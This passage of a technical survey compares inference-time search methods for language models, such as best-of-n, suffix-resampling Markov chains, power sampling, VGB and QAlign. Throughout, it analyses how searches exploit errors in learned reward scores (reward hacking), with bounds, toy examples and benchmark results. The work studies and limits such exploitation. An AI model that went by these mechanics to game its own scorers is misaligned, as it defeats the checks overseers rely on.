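All of these limits assume that the base model wrote every piece of the text. A token edit can insert a token from another source, such as a random choice from the vocabulary, a masked language model, or a calculation of which token would raise the score most. The base model may assign that token a very low probability. If the probability is one in a million at that position, a search that always makes this edit is at least 13.8 nats from the base model after a single change, which is farther than best-of-n can get with a million draws. A few more edits of this kind can produce text that no feasible number of base-model draws would contain.

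Limiting the number of revisions in self-refinement doesn't limit KL divergence either, because the model writes each revision from a different prompt. Wahi makes a related point that, when revising prompts, a one-line instruction can change a model's behavior a great deal and a long addition can hardly change it at all.

The target distribution can limit how far a search moves from the base model. If the proxy score runs from 0 to 1, no output is more than e^(1/β) times as likely under the target as under the base model. With β at 0.1, that is a factor of about 22,000, or 10 nats. A converged chain of token edits stays within this limit because its acceptance rule includes the base model's probability. A search that uses the same edits but accepts every increase in the score has no such limit.

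### Are small steps safer?

This suggests a policy of taking small steps and staying close to the base model, where the reward model has seen plenty of training examples. There is some mathematical support for it. Wahi defines the proxy gap as the average proxy score minus the average true quality. If the errors of the score on individual outputs all lie within a range of width M, then a search at KL divergence d changes the gap by at most

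M · √(d / 2)

When the proxy and true quality both range from 0 to 1, M can be as large as 2. At 0.01 nats, the gap can then change by at most 0.14, which is a useful guarantee. At the 1.84 nats of best-of-16, the limit is 1.92, barely below the maximum possible change of 2.

The five-output example also includes a restricted method, meant to represent limited changes to a prompt. It can only multiply the probabilities of outputs 1 to 5 by e^(−t), 1, e^t, e^(1.5t) and e^(2t), respectively, and then rescale them to add up to 1. It chooses the t between −2 and 2 that gives the highest average proxy score.

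| Method | True quality with proxy A | True quality with proxy B |
|---|---|---|
| Single draw | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Restricted method | 0.60 | 0.04 |
| Best-of-8 | 0.68 | 0.003 |
| Best-of-4,096 | 0.10 | 0.00 |

With proxy A, the restriction limits reward hacking. Best-of-n is slightly better at n = 8, but at large n it returns output 5 almost every time, and the restricted method cannot shift that far. Proxy B has its largest error on output 1, which the base model already produces half the time. The restricted method needs only a small shift to favor this output, and it ends with a true quality of 0.04 and a proxy score of 0.87. It does far more damage than with proxy A, even though it moves a shorter distance (0.44 nats compared with 1.22).

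The probabilities and scores in this example are invented, not taken from a language model. The example disproves the general rule that small steps are safer, but it doesn't show how often the rule fails in practice. Proxy B is also an unusually bad score. Its mean squared error over base-model outputs is about 25 times that of proxy A, and checking a handful of ordinary answers would probably expose the problem. A mild preference for longer or more confident answers is a more plausible error near the base model. Such a check may miss it, and a series of small edits can exploit it a few words at a time.

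### Errors that ordinary testing misses

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* starts from a common measure of a reward model's error, the squared error averaged over base-model outputs. Here ε denotes the square root of this average. How much harm can best-of-n do when ε is small?

Suppose the score is exact except on 1 percent of outputs, which it overrates by 0.5. Then ε² is 0.01 · 0.25, so the root-mean-square error ε is only 0.05. But a hundred draws will include at least one of these outputs 63 percent of the time, and best-of-100 will return it if the overrating puts it on top. More generally, an error confined to a fraction 1/n of outputs can be as large as ε√n. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* proves that in some cases the loss in true quality, measured against a comparison distribution of good answers, grows in proportion to ε√n, apart from logarithmic factors.

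Drawing more samples also has a benefit, since it makes a good answer more likely to be among the candidates. The paper's upper bound on the loss adds the two effects:

loss ≲ C / n + ε√n

Here C is a coverage coefficient, taken as an average over good answers rather than the maximum, and the formula omits constants and logarithms. The search may miss the good answers if n is small, but it finds the errors if n is large. Even with the best n, the loss is sometimes no lower than the order of ε^(2/3), although a better method could reach the order of ε when C is modest. If ε is 0.001, ε^(2/3) is 0.01, ten times as large.

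The better method is called InferenceTimePessimism. It also uses full regeneration but aims at a different target:

π(y) = p(y) · max(0, (r(y) − λ) / β)

where λ is a cutoff set so that the probabilities add up to 1. The algorithm draws n outputs, estimates λ from their scores, and then goes through outputs one by one, accepting each with a probability proportional to its score above the cutoff. Weights therefore rise in a straight line instead of exponentially. With scores from 0 to 1 and β at 0.1, the largest possible weight is about 11, compared with 22,000 for the exponential target. A rare output with an inflated score cannot dominate, and once n is large enough for the chosen β, the guarantee no longer gets worse as n grows.

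The experiments used questions with a single correct answer. On grade-school mathematics with the smallest of four reward models, best-of-8,192 lowered Phi-3-Mini's accuracy by 5.6 percent relative to a single draw, while the pessimistic method raised it by 0.9 percent. With stronger reward models, the two methods often showed no statistically significant difference. The paper's explanation is that the average and maximum coverage coefficients are equal when the comparison distribution consists of the base model's correct answers in their usual proportions, so best-of-n with a well-chosen n is already near the optimum.

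Two later papers dispute the remedy. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) argue that it is too conservative because it penalizes all unusual answers alike. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary answers, and subtract its prediction error from the score. With 512 samples per question, this raised accuracy on the same kind of mathematics problems from 71.5 to 81.1 percent. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) measure how often an answer wins a pairwise comparison instead of its average quality. They prove that earlier alternatives to best-of-n are suboptimal by that measure. Best-of-n can still be hacked, and they propose a variant that provably cannot be.

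All of these methods change the score, the target or the selection rule, but still regenerate each answer in full. A penalty on individual answers could in principle work with any move. But a penalty that works with independent draws may not work with a chain of edits, because the edits could also lead to unusual text that the penalty doesn't detect.

### Where more search stops helping

Khalaf and colleagues prove that true quality has at most one turning point as selection gets stronger, both for best-of-n and for the exponential target as β shrinks. True quality can therefore rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall throughout, or fall and then rise. In the five-output example under best-of-n, true quality with proxy A rises to a peak at n = 8 and then falls. With proxy B it falls throughout, and even best-of-2 cuts it from 0.31 to 0.18.

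The hacking threshold is the peak of the second shape. To see where it falls, suppose an answer's true quality equals its proxy percentile, except that the top 5 percent of answers are worthless. Best-of-n then has an average true quality of

n / (n + 1) · 0.95^(n + 1)

This rises from 0.45 at n = 1 to 0.62 at n = 4, then falls below its starting value by n = 14. If only the top 1 percent are worthless, the peak comes at about n = 10, so a flaw that affects one answer in a hundred begins to outweigh the gains from further draws long before the hundredth.

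Soft best-of-n picks one of n candidates at random, with higher-scoring ones more likely. It reaches the threshold when the covariance between true quality and proxy percentile, among the answers it returns, is zero. Selecting harder helps until then because the higher-scoring answers among those returned are still better on average, but beyond the threshold they are worse. HedgeTune, the algorithm Khalaf and colleagues based on these conditions, needs true-quality ratings for a sample of answers to find the threshold. Softer selection may not achieve much without such tuning. In tests on robot-control models with 75 candidates, *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found only a modest improvement, and no single setting was best for both task success and safety under every type of error.

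The theorem assumes that true quality is a fixed function of the proxy percentile. Best-of-n and the exponential target meet this condition because they keep the base model's mix of answers at each score. In a chain of edits that stops early, the mix of sound and hacked answers at a given score can change as the search goes on. True quality might then peak several times during the search, and a stopping threshold measured for best-of-n would be unreliable for the chain.

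### Errors in scores of unfinished text

A search that scores unfinished text has many more chances to go wrong. The three-letter example from Rohatgi and colleagues shows how the errors add up. The base model writes a, b or c with equal probability at each of H positions, and the target distribution gives equal probability to every text without a c. If a partial text has no c and k letters remain, its true value is (2/3)^k, the probability that none of those letters is a c.

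Now suppose the learned score is 10 percent too high for every beginning that ends in a, and exact otherwise. A sampler that chooses each letter according to the score picks a over b with odds of 1.1 to 1, so it writes a 52.4 percent of the time. In a text of 100 letters this adds about 2.4 a's, half a standard deviation. In a text of 10,000 letters it adds 238, nearly five standard deviations, so almost every text the sampler produces would have a highly unusual number of a's under the target. The excess grows in proportion to the length H, while the standard deviation grows only with √H.

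Keeping the highest-scoring option at each step is worse. If a search draws 16 letters and keeps the highest-scoring one, at least one is an a more than 99.8 percent of the time, and the error always gives an a the highest score, so the text ends up almost entirely a's. This is the earlier block-by-block procedure with one-letter blocks, and all the distance it can cover goes into exploiting a 10 percent error.

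Rohatgi and colleagues' remedy, called VGB, is a random walk over texts. At each step it stays where it is with probability one half. Otherwise it either deletes the last letter, with a weight equal to the score of the current text, or adds a letter, with a weight equal to the base model's probability for that letter times the score of the longer text. In the middle of a 10,000-letter text, a move is a deletion 51.2 percent of the time if the current text ends in a, and 48.8 percent of the time if it ends in b. The walk adds too many a's but also deletes too many, and the two errors cancel.

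Mistakes in the earlier scores cancel exactly because the weights satisfy detailed balance. A finished text connects to only one other text, the one a letter shorter, and the weight of that connection is the base model's probability for the finished text times its final score. If the final score is exact, finished texts therefore appear in exactly the right proportions. Mistakes in the earlier scores affect only how long the walk spends on unfinished text.

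Erasing also helps when a choice affects the score only later. In another of Rohatgi and colleagues' examples, the base model writes random binary digits, and the target favors texts with more ones. The score of a beginning reflects every digit except the last, so a step-by-step sampler gets no guidance about the digit it is choosing and does no better than the base model. A walk that can go back can use the score from one step later, which does reflect that digit.

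The correction requires much more computation. A step-by-step sampler finishes after H steps, whereas VGB's guarantee requires on the order of H³ steps, or H² with a modification. The guarantee also assumes that each intermediate score is within a fixed factor of the true value. Zhu and Lu assume instead that each score is within a factor 1 + ε of the average score one step later, which allows errors to build up along the text. Under that assumption, they prove that any method needs at least on the order of (1 + ε)^(2T/3) operations in the worst case, where T is the number of steps. This is manageable if ε is around 1/T, but a 10 percent error over a thousand steps makes it infeasible.

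VGB prevents small errors in scoring unfinished text from growing into large ones, but it does not correct errors in the final score. If a reward model overrates flattering answers once they are complete, the target distribution gives those answers too much probability, and the walk will return them at that inflated rate.

In experiments, Rohatgi and colleagues trained the intermediate scores instead of inventing errors for them. They stopped each walk at the first finished text, which can bias the results. On the three-letter task, VGB's outputs were closer to the target than the step-by-step sampler's, and the advantage grew with length. The researchers also had a small language model write test cases for a Python function, with both methods using exact final scores. VGB's error in the distribution of test-case lengths was 69.8, compared with 92.2 for the step-by-step sampler. The step-by-step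 sampler did slightly better on the test cases' data types, but the difference was within the statistical error.

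## Experiments with exact scores: likelihood and grammar

A program can compute some scores exactly, such as the probability the base model assigns to a text or whether the text obeys a grammar. Experiments with these scores come closest to measuring reach alone, because there is no learned scorer whose errors the search could exploit. If one move finds higher-scoring texts than another on the same budget, it has reached texts that the other missed. Most of these experiments also measure accuracy, because a likely text can still contain a wrong answer.

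### The power distribution

Much of this work uses Karan and Du's target, called the power distribution:

π(y) = p(y)^α / Σ p(z)^α

The sum runs over all texts z. When α is 4, a text that is twice as probable as another under the base model becomes 16 times as probable.

This is easy to confuse with low-temperature sampling, which raises each next-token distribution to the power α, rescales it, and then draws the token. The two already differ for texts of two tokens. Suppose a model writes ab with probability 0.44, ba with 0.28 and bb with 0.28, and never writes aa. With α = 2 (a temperature of 1/2), the probabilities are:

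| Text | Base model | Power distribution | Low temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| ab | 0.440 | 0.553 | 0.382 |
| ba | 0.280 | 0.224 | 0.309 |
| bb | 0.280 | 0.224 | 0.309 |

The letter b starts 56 percent of texts and a starts 44 percent. Low-temperature sampling squares these first-token probabilities, which widens the gap and makes the most likely text, ab, rarer than it was. The power distribution instead raises the probabilities of complete texts to a power, which makes ab more common.

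Zhou and colleagues prove that the low-temperature distribution and the power distribution can be almost disjoint. In one version of their construction, a model starts with b ten times as often as with a. After a, there is only one way to continue, and after b, there are 100 equally likely ways. With α = 4, low-temperature sampling starts with a in about one of 10,000 texts, while the power distribution starts with a 99 percent of the time.

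Karan and Du argue that this preference suits reasoning, because some early tokens look attractive on average but lead only to mediocre continuations. But the same preference would do harm if the 100 continuations after b were all wordings of the correct solution.

### Resampling endings block by block

To approximate the power distribution, Karan and Du use the same kind of move as QAlign, redrawing the text after a uniformly chosen cut. Their sampler writes in blocks of 192 tokens, up to 3,072 tokens in total, and after each block it makes ten attempts to revise the text so far. It draws each new ending at temperature 1/α and accepts or rejects it by Metropolis-Hastings.

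The choice of temperature gives the acceptance rule a simple form. At each position t, let Z_t be the sum of p(v | text so far)^α over every possible next token v. This is close to 1 when the model is nearly sure of the next token and small when it is undecided. The sampler draws a token with probability p^α / Z_t, so the probabilities of the tokens themselves cancel. For texts of equal length, this leaves

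A = min(1, product of Z_t over the new ending / product of Z_t over the old ending)

The chain therefore favors endings along which the model's next-token probabilities were concentrated on few tokens. In the two-token example, Z is 1 after a and 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 after b. The chain always accepts a proposal to replace ba with ab, and accepts the reverse half the time. This changes the split between a and b from 38% and 62% under low-temperature sampling to 55% and 45%, which matches the power distribution.

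With N attempts per block of B tokens, an answer of T tokens requires generating about N · T / (4B) times as many tokens as a single draw. In one of Karan and Du's tests, the average answer was 679 tokens, which gives a factor of 8.84. At the full 3,072 tokens, the factor would be 40.

They tested the sampler on MATH500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, with α set to 4. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, solved 49.6 percent with ordinary sampling and 74.8 percent with power sampling. After training with GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, it solved 78.5 percent. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, power sampling beat GRPO on all three models tested, although the GRPO training had used only mathematics.

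A single low-temperature draw scored 69.0 percent on MATH500, which accounts for 19 of the 25 points gained. Redrawing endings added the other 6. With the other two models, redrawing added 8 and 3 points on MATH500, and across all three models it added 6 to 15 points on HumanEval. Most of the benefit came from the first two attempts per block, which raised accuracy by 3 to 4 points over none. Going from two attempts to ten added at most the same amount again.

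### Cutting where entropy rises

Zhou and colleagues changed only how the sampler chooses where to cut. It cuts at each position with probability proportional to the fourth power of the rise in next-token entropy there, so it is 16 times as likely to cut where the rise is twice as large. Because these probabilities depend on the text, the acceptance rule also includes the probability of choosing the same cut in the new text, divided by its probability in the old one.

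Besides counting distinct final answers after large and small rises, they compared the wording of the endings. The average edit distance between endings, as a fraction of their length, was 0.287 after large rises and 0.216 after small ones. Some of that difference could be formatting, so they also had a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, label the sampler's cuts without knowing which method had made them. It labeled 19.6 percent of entropy-based cuts on MATH500 as being at decision points, compared with 5.6 percent of uniform cuts. On HumanEval the figures were 29.0 and 9.3 percent. By these labels, entropy-based cuts are about three times as likely to be at decision points, though most are still elsewhere.

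The table gives accuracy in percent, with uniform cuts first and entropy-based cuts second. GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level science questions, and AIME26 consists of 30 hard competition problems from 2026.

| Model | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA Diamond | AIME26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.4 → 71.9 | 66.8 → 68.9 | 29.4 → 30.2 | 8.2 → 9.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 73.1 → 79.0 | 59.8 → 59.9 | 32.4 → 34.1 | 9.5 → 13.1 |
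| Qwen3-8B-Base | 79.5 → 80.2 | 75.8 → 79.3 | 38.8 → 40.0 | 9.5 → 10.3 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 49.1 → 49.7 | 64.9 → 65.6 | 31.8 → 32.8 | 2.9 → 3.1 |
| Phi-4-mini | 68.7 → 68.8 | 67.9 → 68.4 | 32.0 → 33.3 | 8.0 → 8.7 |

Entropy-based cuts score higher in all 20 cells, as the reasoning-tree theorem suggests they should, but half of the gains are below one point. Zhou and colleagues tested six of the differences for statistical significance, accounting for the tendency of repeated runs on the same question to agree. Only the differences for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500 and Qwen3-8B-Base on HumanEval were significant. In the runs used for these tests, uniform cuts scored slightly higher for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on HumanEval, at 60.3 against 58.7. The advantage of entropy-based cuts is probably real, but it is large in only some of the cells.

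Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, developed another entropy-based sampler. It skips blocks in which the model was never very uncertain, cuts a little before high-entropy tokens, and draws five candidate endings at each step. It matched or beat every competing method in 5 of 9 combinations of model and benchmark, and ran up to 12.6 times as fast as the uniform sampler. Because the sampler makes several changes at once, these results can't be attributed to where it cuts alone.

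Guo and colleagues also varied how far back the sampler could cut. Allowing cuts anywhere in the text worked better for mathematics and science, while restricting them to the current block worked better for code. They suggest that mistakes spread through a derivation but tend to stay within a block of code. Their acceptance rule leaves out the correction for entropy-based cuts. The omission made no detectable difference to likelihood when cuts stayed within the block, but the version that could cut anywhere returned more likely texts than the uniform sampler did.

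### The same tokens spent on independent draws

The comparison with best-of-n is the most relevant to local edits versus full resampling. For each question, Zhou and colleagues counted every token their sampler generated, including rejected endings. They then drew independent answers until these contained at least as many tokens in total, and returned the answer with the highest average log-probability per token.

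| Model and benchmark | Entropy-based cuts | Best-of-n, ordinary draws | Best-of-n, low-temperature draws | One low-temperature draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 78.8 | 75.7 | 74.4 | 69.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 58.9 | 49.1 | 61.0 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, AIME26 | 13.3 | 10.4 | 4.1 | 6.2 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, MATH500 | 80.1 | 78.2 | 74.4 | 77.6 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, HumanEval | 77.8 | 68.4 | 74.7 | 72.3 |
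| Qwen3-8B-Base, AIME26 | 9.9 | 9.7 | 3.1 | 6.2 |

The chain beats best-of-n with ordinary draws in every row, and the difference is significant on MATH500 and HumanEval. It beats best-of-n with low-temperature draws in five of six rows. But in three rows, picking the most likely of many low-temperature draws did worse than taking just one. Best-of-n had at least as many answers to choose from, so the score is what made it worse in those rows. Best-of-n ranks answers by average log-probability, while the power distribution depends on the total, so the experiment changes both the move and the score. It therefore doesn't show how much of the chain's lead comes from reach.

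Uniform cuts do less well by this standard. In separate runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, they scored 72.1 on MATH500 and 9.5 on AIME26, both below best-of-n with ordinary draws. On HumanEval, however, they scored 11 points above it. Suffix resampling seems to need well-placed cuts to beat independent draws on mathematics.

### Sampling or hill climbing?

In *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) doubt that these gains come from approaching the power distribution. They ran a Metropolis-Hastings chain for 400 steps and compared it with a greedy hill climber, which ignores the proposal probabilities in the acceptance rule. As α increased, the chain behaved more like the climber and stayed at high-likelihood texts instead of exploring.

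Their explanation is that the likelihood term comes to dominate the proposal term. This is hard to reconcile with the acceptance rule above. If the sampler draws endings at temperature 1/α, the proposal term cancels the probability of every token drawn, so it cannot be negligible. The two rules may still make mostly the same decisions, because endings along which a model is confident also tend to be likely.

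Talwar and colleagues' accuracy results are for a different sampler, Power-SMC, which Azizi and colleagues developed. It extends a population of partial answers, called particles, one token at a time. Each particle has a weight that corrects for the difference between the distribution the sampler draws from and the target distribution. When a few particles hold most of the weight, the sampler copies those and drops others. In a run with 64 particles, the effective number of particles fell to about 8 within 64 tokens of each reset, and the final population had only six distinct beginnings.

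Talwar and colleagues then replaced the weights with a cruder rule. Their baseline generates 16 low-temperature answers in parallel. Every 64 tokens, it keeps the 4 most likely partial answers and copies them to get back to 16. On MATH500 with Qwen2.5-7B, this scored 70.0 percent, compared with 70.6 for Power-SMC and 63.1 for one low-temperature draw, so it recovers more than nine-tenths of Power-SMC's gain over the single draw. With Phi-3.5-mini it recovers about four-fifths, and with the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B the two methods tie at 76.9 percent.

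Talwar and colleagues call this baseline a form of best-of-n, but it keeps promising beginnings and redraws only what follows, much like the block-by-block selection discussed earlier. Ordinary best-of-n, choosing by average log-probability, reached 67.2 percent with Qwen2.5-7B, achieving only a little over half of the gain. On this benchmark, elaborate weights therefore add little to simple selection, but keeping good beginnings helps.

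On GPQA, by contrast, best-of-n with independent draws scored slightly higher than Power-SMC for all three models, and the baseline that kept beginnings scored lower than even a single low-temperature draw. Discarding 12 of 16 beginnings after only 64 tokens may commit the search too early on these questions.

Zhou and colleagues and Talwar and colleagues seem to disagree about whether best-of-n is good enough, but they mostly compare different things. Zhou and colleagues compare a Metropolis-Hastings chain with independent draws that use the same number of tokens. Talwar and colleagues' closest comparison is between a particle sampler and a method that selects beginnings. Even for ordinary draws from Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500, Karan and Du report 49.8 percent, Zhou and colleagues 35.9 and Talwar and colleagues 39.0, so only differences within a paper are safe to interpret.

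The two papers disagree about the cause. Zhou and colleagues interpret their accuracy gains as evidence of faster mixing, while Talwar and colleagues argue that samplers of this kind remain far from the target distribution on realistic budgets. Zhou and colleagues found that entropy-based cuts return more likely texts than uniform cuts, but a better hill climber would also return more likely texts. Settling the disagreement requires measuring distance from the power distribution, as well as likelihood and accuracy.

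### Chains that exchange texts

If chains do get stuck, giving them a way to jump should help. Theodoropoulos and colleagues tested this with parallel tempering. They run several chains at different powers and regularly offer neighboring chains a swap of their complete texts. Chains at low powers accept unlikely texts more readily and move around more, while the highest-power chain supplies the answer. For powers α₁ < α₂ and current texts y₁ and y₂, the acceptance probability is

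A = min(1, exp((α₂ − α₁) · (log p(y₁) − log p(y₂))))

A swap always succeeds if it gives the higher-power chain a more likely text. If that chain's new text would be 1 nat less likely than its current one and the powers are 2 and 4, the swap succeeds 14 percent of the time. Swaps let a chain replace its whole answer at once without generating any text.

With Qwen3-8B, this method solved 88.0 percent of MATH500, while a single chain that generated as many tokens solved 85.6 percent. On AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, the method solved 78.3 percent and the single chain 75.3 percent. A second control ran the same set of chains without swaps and took a majority vote over their answers. Adding swaps raised the vote's accuracy from 87.4 to 90.0 percent on MATH500 and from 58.9 to 61.6 percent on GPQA. Since the number of chains, the budget and the voting rule were the same, this is fairly direct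 evidence that chains that only redraw endings miss good answers that larger jumps can reach.

Standard power sampling also looks weaker on newer models. In the same paper, it scored 82.2 percent on MATH500 with Qwen3-8B, while ordinary sampling scored 83.9 percent.

### When reaching the target makes answers worse

To test the power distribution separately from the samplers, Talwar and colleagues trained models to match it. With this training, the instruction-tuned Qwen model scored 78.4 percent on MATH500 and 41.0 percent on GPQA, higher than with any other method they tried. Phi-3.5-mini scored 43.6 percent on MATH500, below Power-SMC's 46.6 percent. Training the base version of Qwen2.5-7B failed because its outputs became far too short.

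Short outputs have an advantage because each extra token multiplies a text's probability by at most 1. Suppose a 600-token solution loses 0.3 nats per token and a useless 10-token reply loses 2. Their log-probabilities are −180 and −20, so the reply is e¹⁶⁰ times as likely even before α magnifies the difference. A search that favors the reply is exploiting a flaw in its score, even though no learned scorer is involved. Samplers that stop early avoid this problem because they never get close to the target.

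Favoring likely texts can also make a majority vote less accurate. Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, replaced ordinary sampling with power sampling in votes over eight answers. Accuracy fell in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark, by as much as 18.5 points.

An example shows how this can happen even when single answers improve. Suppose three correct solutions each have probability 0.12, one wrong solution has 0.16, and the remaining 0.48 is spread thinly over thousands of texts with different answers. A single draw is correct 36 percent of the time, and a vote over many draws returns the correct answer. When α is 4, the scattered texts have almost no probability. A single draw is now correct 49 percent of the time, but the wrong solution is drawn the other 51 percent, so the vote returns the wrong answer.

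This also weakens a common argument that power sampling preserves diversity. Karan and Du, for example, cite pass@k, the chance that at least one of k draws is correct. If each draw is correct with probability C, pass@k is 1 − (1 − C)^k. Yang and colleagues note that this value does not depend on how many different correct solutions there are or how the wrong answers are distributed.

### Sampling under a grammar

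With grammar constraints, the target distribution has a more obvious purpose. It is the base model's own distribution, restricted to valid texts. Most ordinary draws from the model can be invalid. In *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for test files for the SQLite database, and 2 of 500 draws satisfied their grammar.

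The usual remedy, grammar-constrained decoding, blocks any token that would make a valid text impossible. This guarantees validity but distorts the distribution. Suppose a model starts with *a* 90 percent of the time and with *b* otherwise, and that only 1 percent of its continuations after *a* are valid, while all of its continuations after *b* are. About 8 percent of valid texts should then start with *a*. Constrained decoding still starts with *a* 90 percent of the time, because *a* can lead to a valid text.

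Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues correct the distortion with Metropolis-Hastings, using constrained decoding to write each proposal. They compare three moves. Restart redraws the whole text, Uniform redraws from a random cut onward, and Priority favors cuts where the model is uncertain, as measured by perplexity. In 30 of the main test's 36 tasks, the model had to write short logical or arithmetic expressions, and in the other 6 it had to give the grammatical structure of a sentence.

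To measure how close each method came to the target, they collected 100 outputs per method and task and computed the KL divergence between the observed frequencies and the base model's probabilities for the same texts. For valid texts, the base model's probabilities are proportional to the target's, so this score differs from the divergence from the target only by a constant for each task. The constant does not change which method is closer on a task, but it distorts the ratios between methods' scores.

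Averaged over tasks, the measured divergence after ten steps was lower than with plain constrained decoding by a factor of 5.07 for Restart, 2.42 for Priority and 2.11 for Uniform. Restart did best even though it regenerates the whole output and keeps nothing from earlier attempts. Part of its lead may come from generating more text, since ten full redraws produce about twice as much as ten redraws from random cuts. The outputs are also short, so there is little earlier work to keep, and only an early cut can undo a bad first token such as the "a" in the example.

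The order reversed when the researchers used the outputs as starting files for fuzzing, a way to find bugs by running software on many altered copies of those files. With 100 starting files per method and an hour of fuzzing, files from Priority covered the most code in SQLite, 33.70 percent of its branches, compared with 28.26 percent for constrained decoding. Restart was again closest to the target but covered the least code of the three moves, although the differences among them were small. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that Priority is better at producing variants of the same file, which may be more useful for fuzzing than a faithful sample of what the model would write.

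## Experiments with learned reward models: suffix resampling and independent samples

Faria and Smith's study of QAlign is the main experiment comparing suffix resampling with independent draws under a learned reward model. QAlign was developed from the translation sampler QUEST.

### QUEST: translations steered by a learned metric

Faria and colleagues built QUEST to produce varied sets of good translations. It scores translations with CometKiwi-XL, a model trained to predict human ratings without using a reference translation. They used two 7-billion-parameter models to translate between English and either German or Russian, and compared chains of 128 steps with 128 ordinary draws.

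Faria and colleagues checked quality with a second learned metric, xCOMET-XL, which, unlike CometKiwi-XL, uses a reference translation. By this metric, QUEST gave a better combination of quality and variety than ordinary sampling in six of eight settings, with gains of up to 2 points between English and Russian. From German to English, however, its translations scored higher than ordinary samples on CometKiwi-XL but lower on xCOMET-XL. This looks like reward hacking, although xCOMET-XL is also only a proxy for quality. The problem was worst on long texts. They attribute this mostly to CometKiwi-XL, which had not been trained on texts of that length, because QUEST kept raising the CometKiwi-XL score at every length.

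The ordinary draws did not use CometKiwi-XL, so the comparison shows the effect of using the metric at all, but not whether suffix resampling beats picking the best of 128 independent translations.

As the theory predicts, QUEST also had trouble fixing early mistakes. At small β, the changes it accepted clustered near the ends of sentences, because resampling from an early point risks completely rewriting a good translation.

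QUEST's target was exp(r/β), without the base model's probability. Because the base model generates the proposals, the acceptance rule has to divide that probability out, so between two endings with equal scores it favors the one with lower probability under the base model. QAlign includes the base model's probability in its target. In a small translation test, the two targets gave similar quality.

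### The QAlign experiments

Faria and Smith first tested QAlign on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, with a reward model made for the task. The reward model started from the weights of the base model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained it on 64 pairs of the base model's answers per question, using the known solutions to choose the pairs. Each method produced 4,096 solutions per problem. They set β to 1 because the chain then accepted about half its proposals on a small sample of training problems.

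Best-of-n improved at first and was ahead of QAlign for a while, but then its error rate rose. Majority voting leveled off early. Weighted majority voting did well up to about 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations, or a few hundred answers, and then fell behind. QAlign kept improving throughout.

The same test was repeated on GSM-Symbolic, which changes the numbers in GSM8K problems and adds irrelevant clauses. The reward model was less reliable there, and both methods that use its scores to select or weight independent samples did worse. QAlign eventually matched plain majority voting. This suggests that QAlign is robust to an unreliable reward model, but it also means that using the reward model brought no improvement over ignoring it.

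The second experiment used a general-purpose reward model from the open Tülu 3 family, with Tülu3-8B-SFT as the base model and 1,024 outputs per question. Faria and Smith again tuned β on GSM8K for 50 percent acceptance and used the resulting value, 0.5, for every benchmark. TruthfulQA contains misleading questions, MMLU-Redux tests academic knowledge, and IFEval tests whether a model follows detailed instructions. The last column shows the results of a majority vote over outputs from a version of the model trained with DPO, which adjusts the weights to fit human preferences.

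| Benchmark | Best-of-n | Majority vote | Weighted majority vote | QAlign | Majority vote, DPO model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 31.6 | 49.4 | 53.0 | 58.0 | 55.8 |
| GSM8K | 74.3 | 86.3 | 85.2 | 87.8 | 87.9 |
| TruthfulQA | 45.3 | 43.7 | 46.1 | 51.5 | 45.4 |
| MMLU-Redux | 57.1 | 59.4 | 62.2 | 62.5 | 62.7 |
| IFEval | 59.3 | 72.6 | 49.5 | 75.4 | 76.2 |
| Average | 53.5 | 62.3 | 59.2 | 67.1 | 65.6 |

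QAlign scores highest on all five benchmarks among methods that use the original model. The DPO model scores slightly higher than QAlign on three of the five, but QAlign has the better average because of its results on MATH500 and TruthfulQA. Best-of-n also started to decline at a smaller budget than it did with the specialized reward model.

These figures come from the second version of the preprint. Its introduction also reports gains of 35, 98 and 57 percent over a single draw, but the headline percentages vary between versions, so it is safer to rely on the table. The abstract that Faria and Smith published at NeurIPS 2025 gives no percentages and no longer mentions GSM-Symbolic.

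### Why best-of-n is a poor control

The 13.6-point gap between QAlign and best-of-n combines the effects of the move, the target and the final choice. The final choice clearly matters a great deal, since a plain majority vote over independent draws beats best-of-n by 8.8 points without using the reward model.

The targets also differ, even though the sample counts are equal. Faria and Smith show that if the base model's scores are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the scores under QAlign's target are too, with an average that is σ²/β higher. The tuning rule gives a rough estimate of this increase. For a chain that redraws whole answers, 50 percent acceptance implies a β of about 1.05σ, so the average score rises by about one standard deviation, roughly as much as with best-of-4. Redrawing only an ending changes the score less, so the same acceptance rate requires a smaller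 β. If a typical redraw replaces half of the score's variance, the average rises about as much as with best-of-7. By comparison, best-of-1,024 raises the average by more than three standard deviations.

Real scores, however, tend to form two clusters for each question, as Faria and Smith found, and a single β cannot suit every question equally. Even so, QAlign probably selected far less aggressively than the best-of-n it was compared with. More steps bring QAlign closer to a fixed target that favors high scores only mildly, whereas more draws make best-of-n select more aggressively. This difference alone could explain why QAlign kept improving and best-of-n declined, regardless of the move QAlign used.

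### Weighted majority voting as a control

Weighted majority voting is a much closer comparison because it would make the same choice as QAlign given unlimited computation. Each answer's weight is proportional to exp(r/β), which corrects for the difference between the base model and QAlign's target. On IFEval, which has no final answers to count, both methods return the output whose wording overlaps most with the others, and weighted voting counts overlap with high-scoring outputs more heavily.

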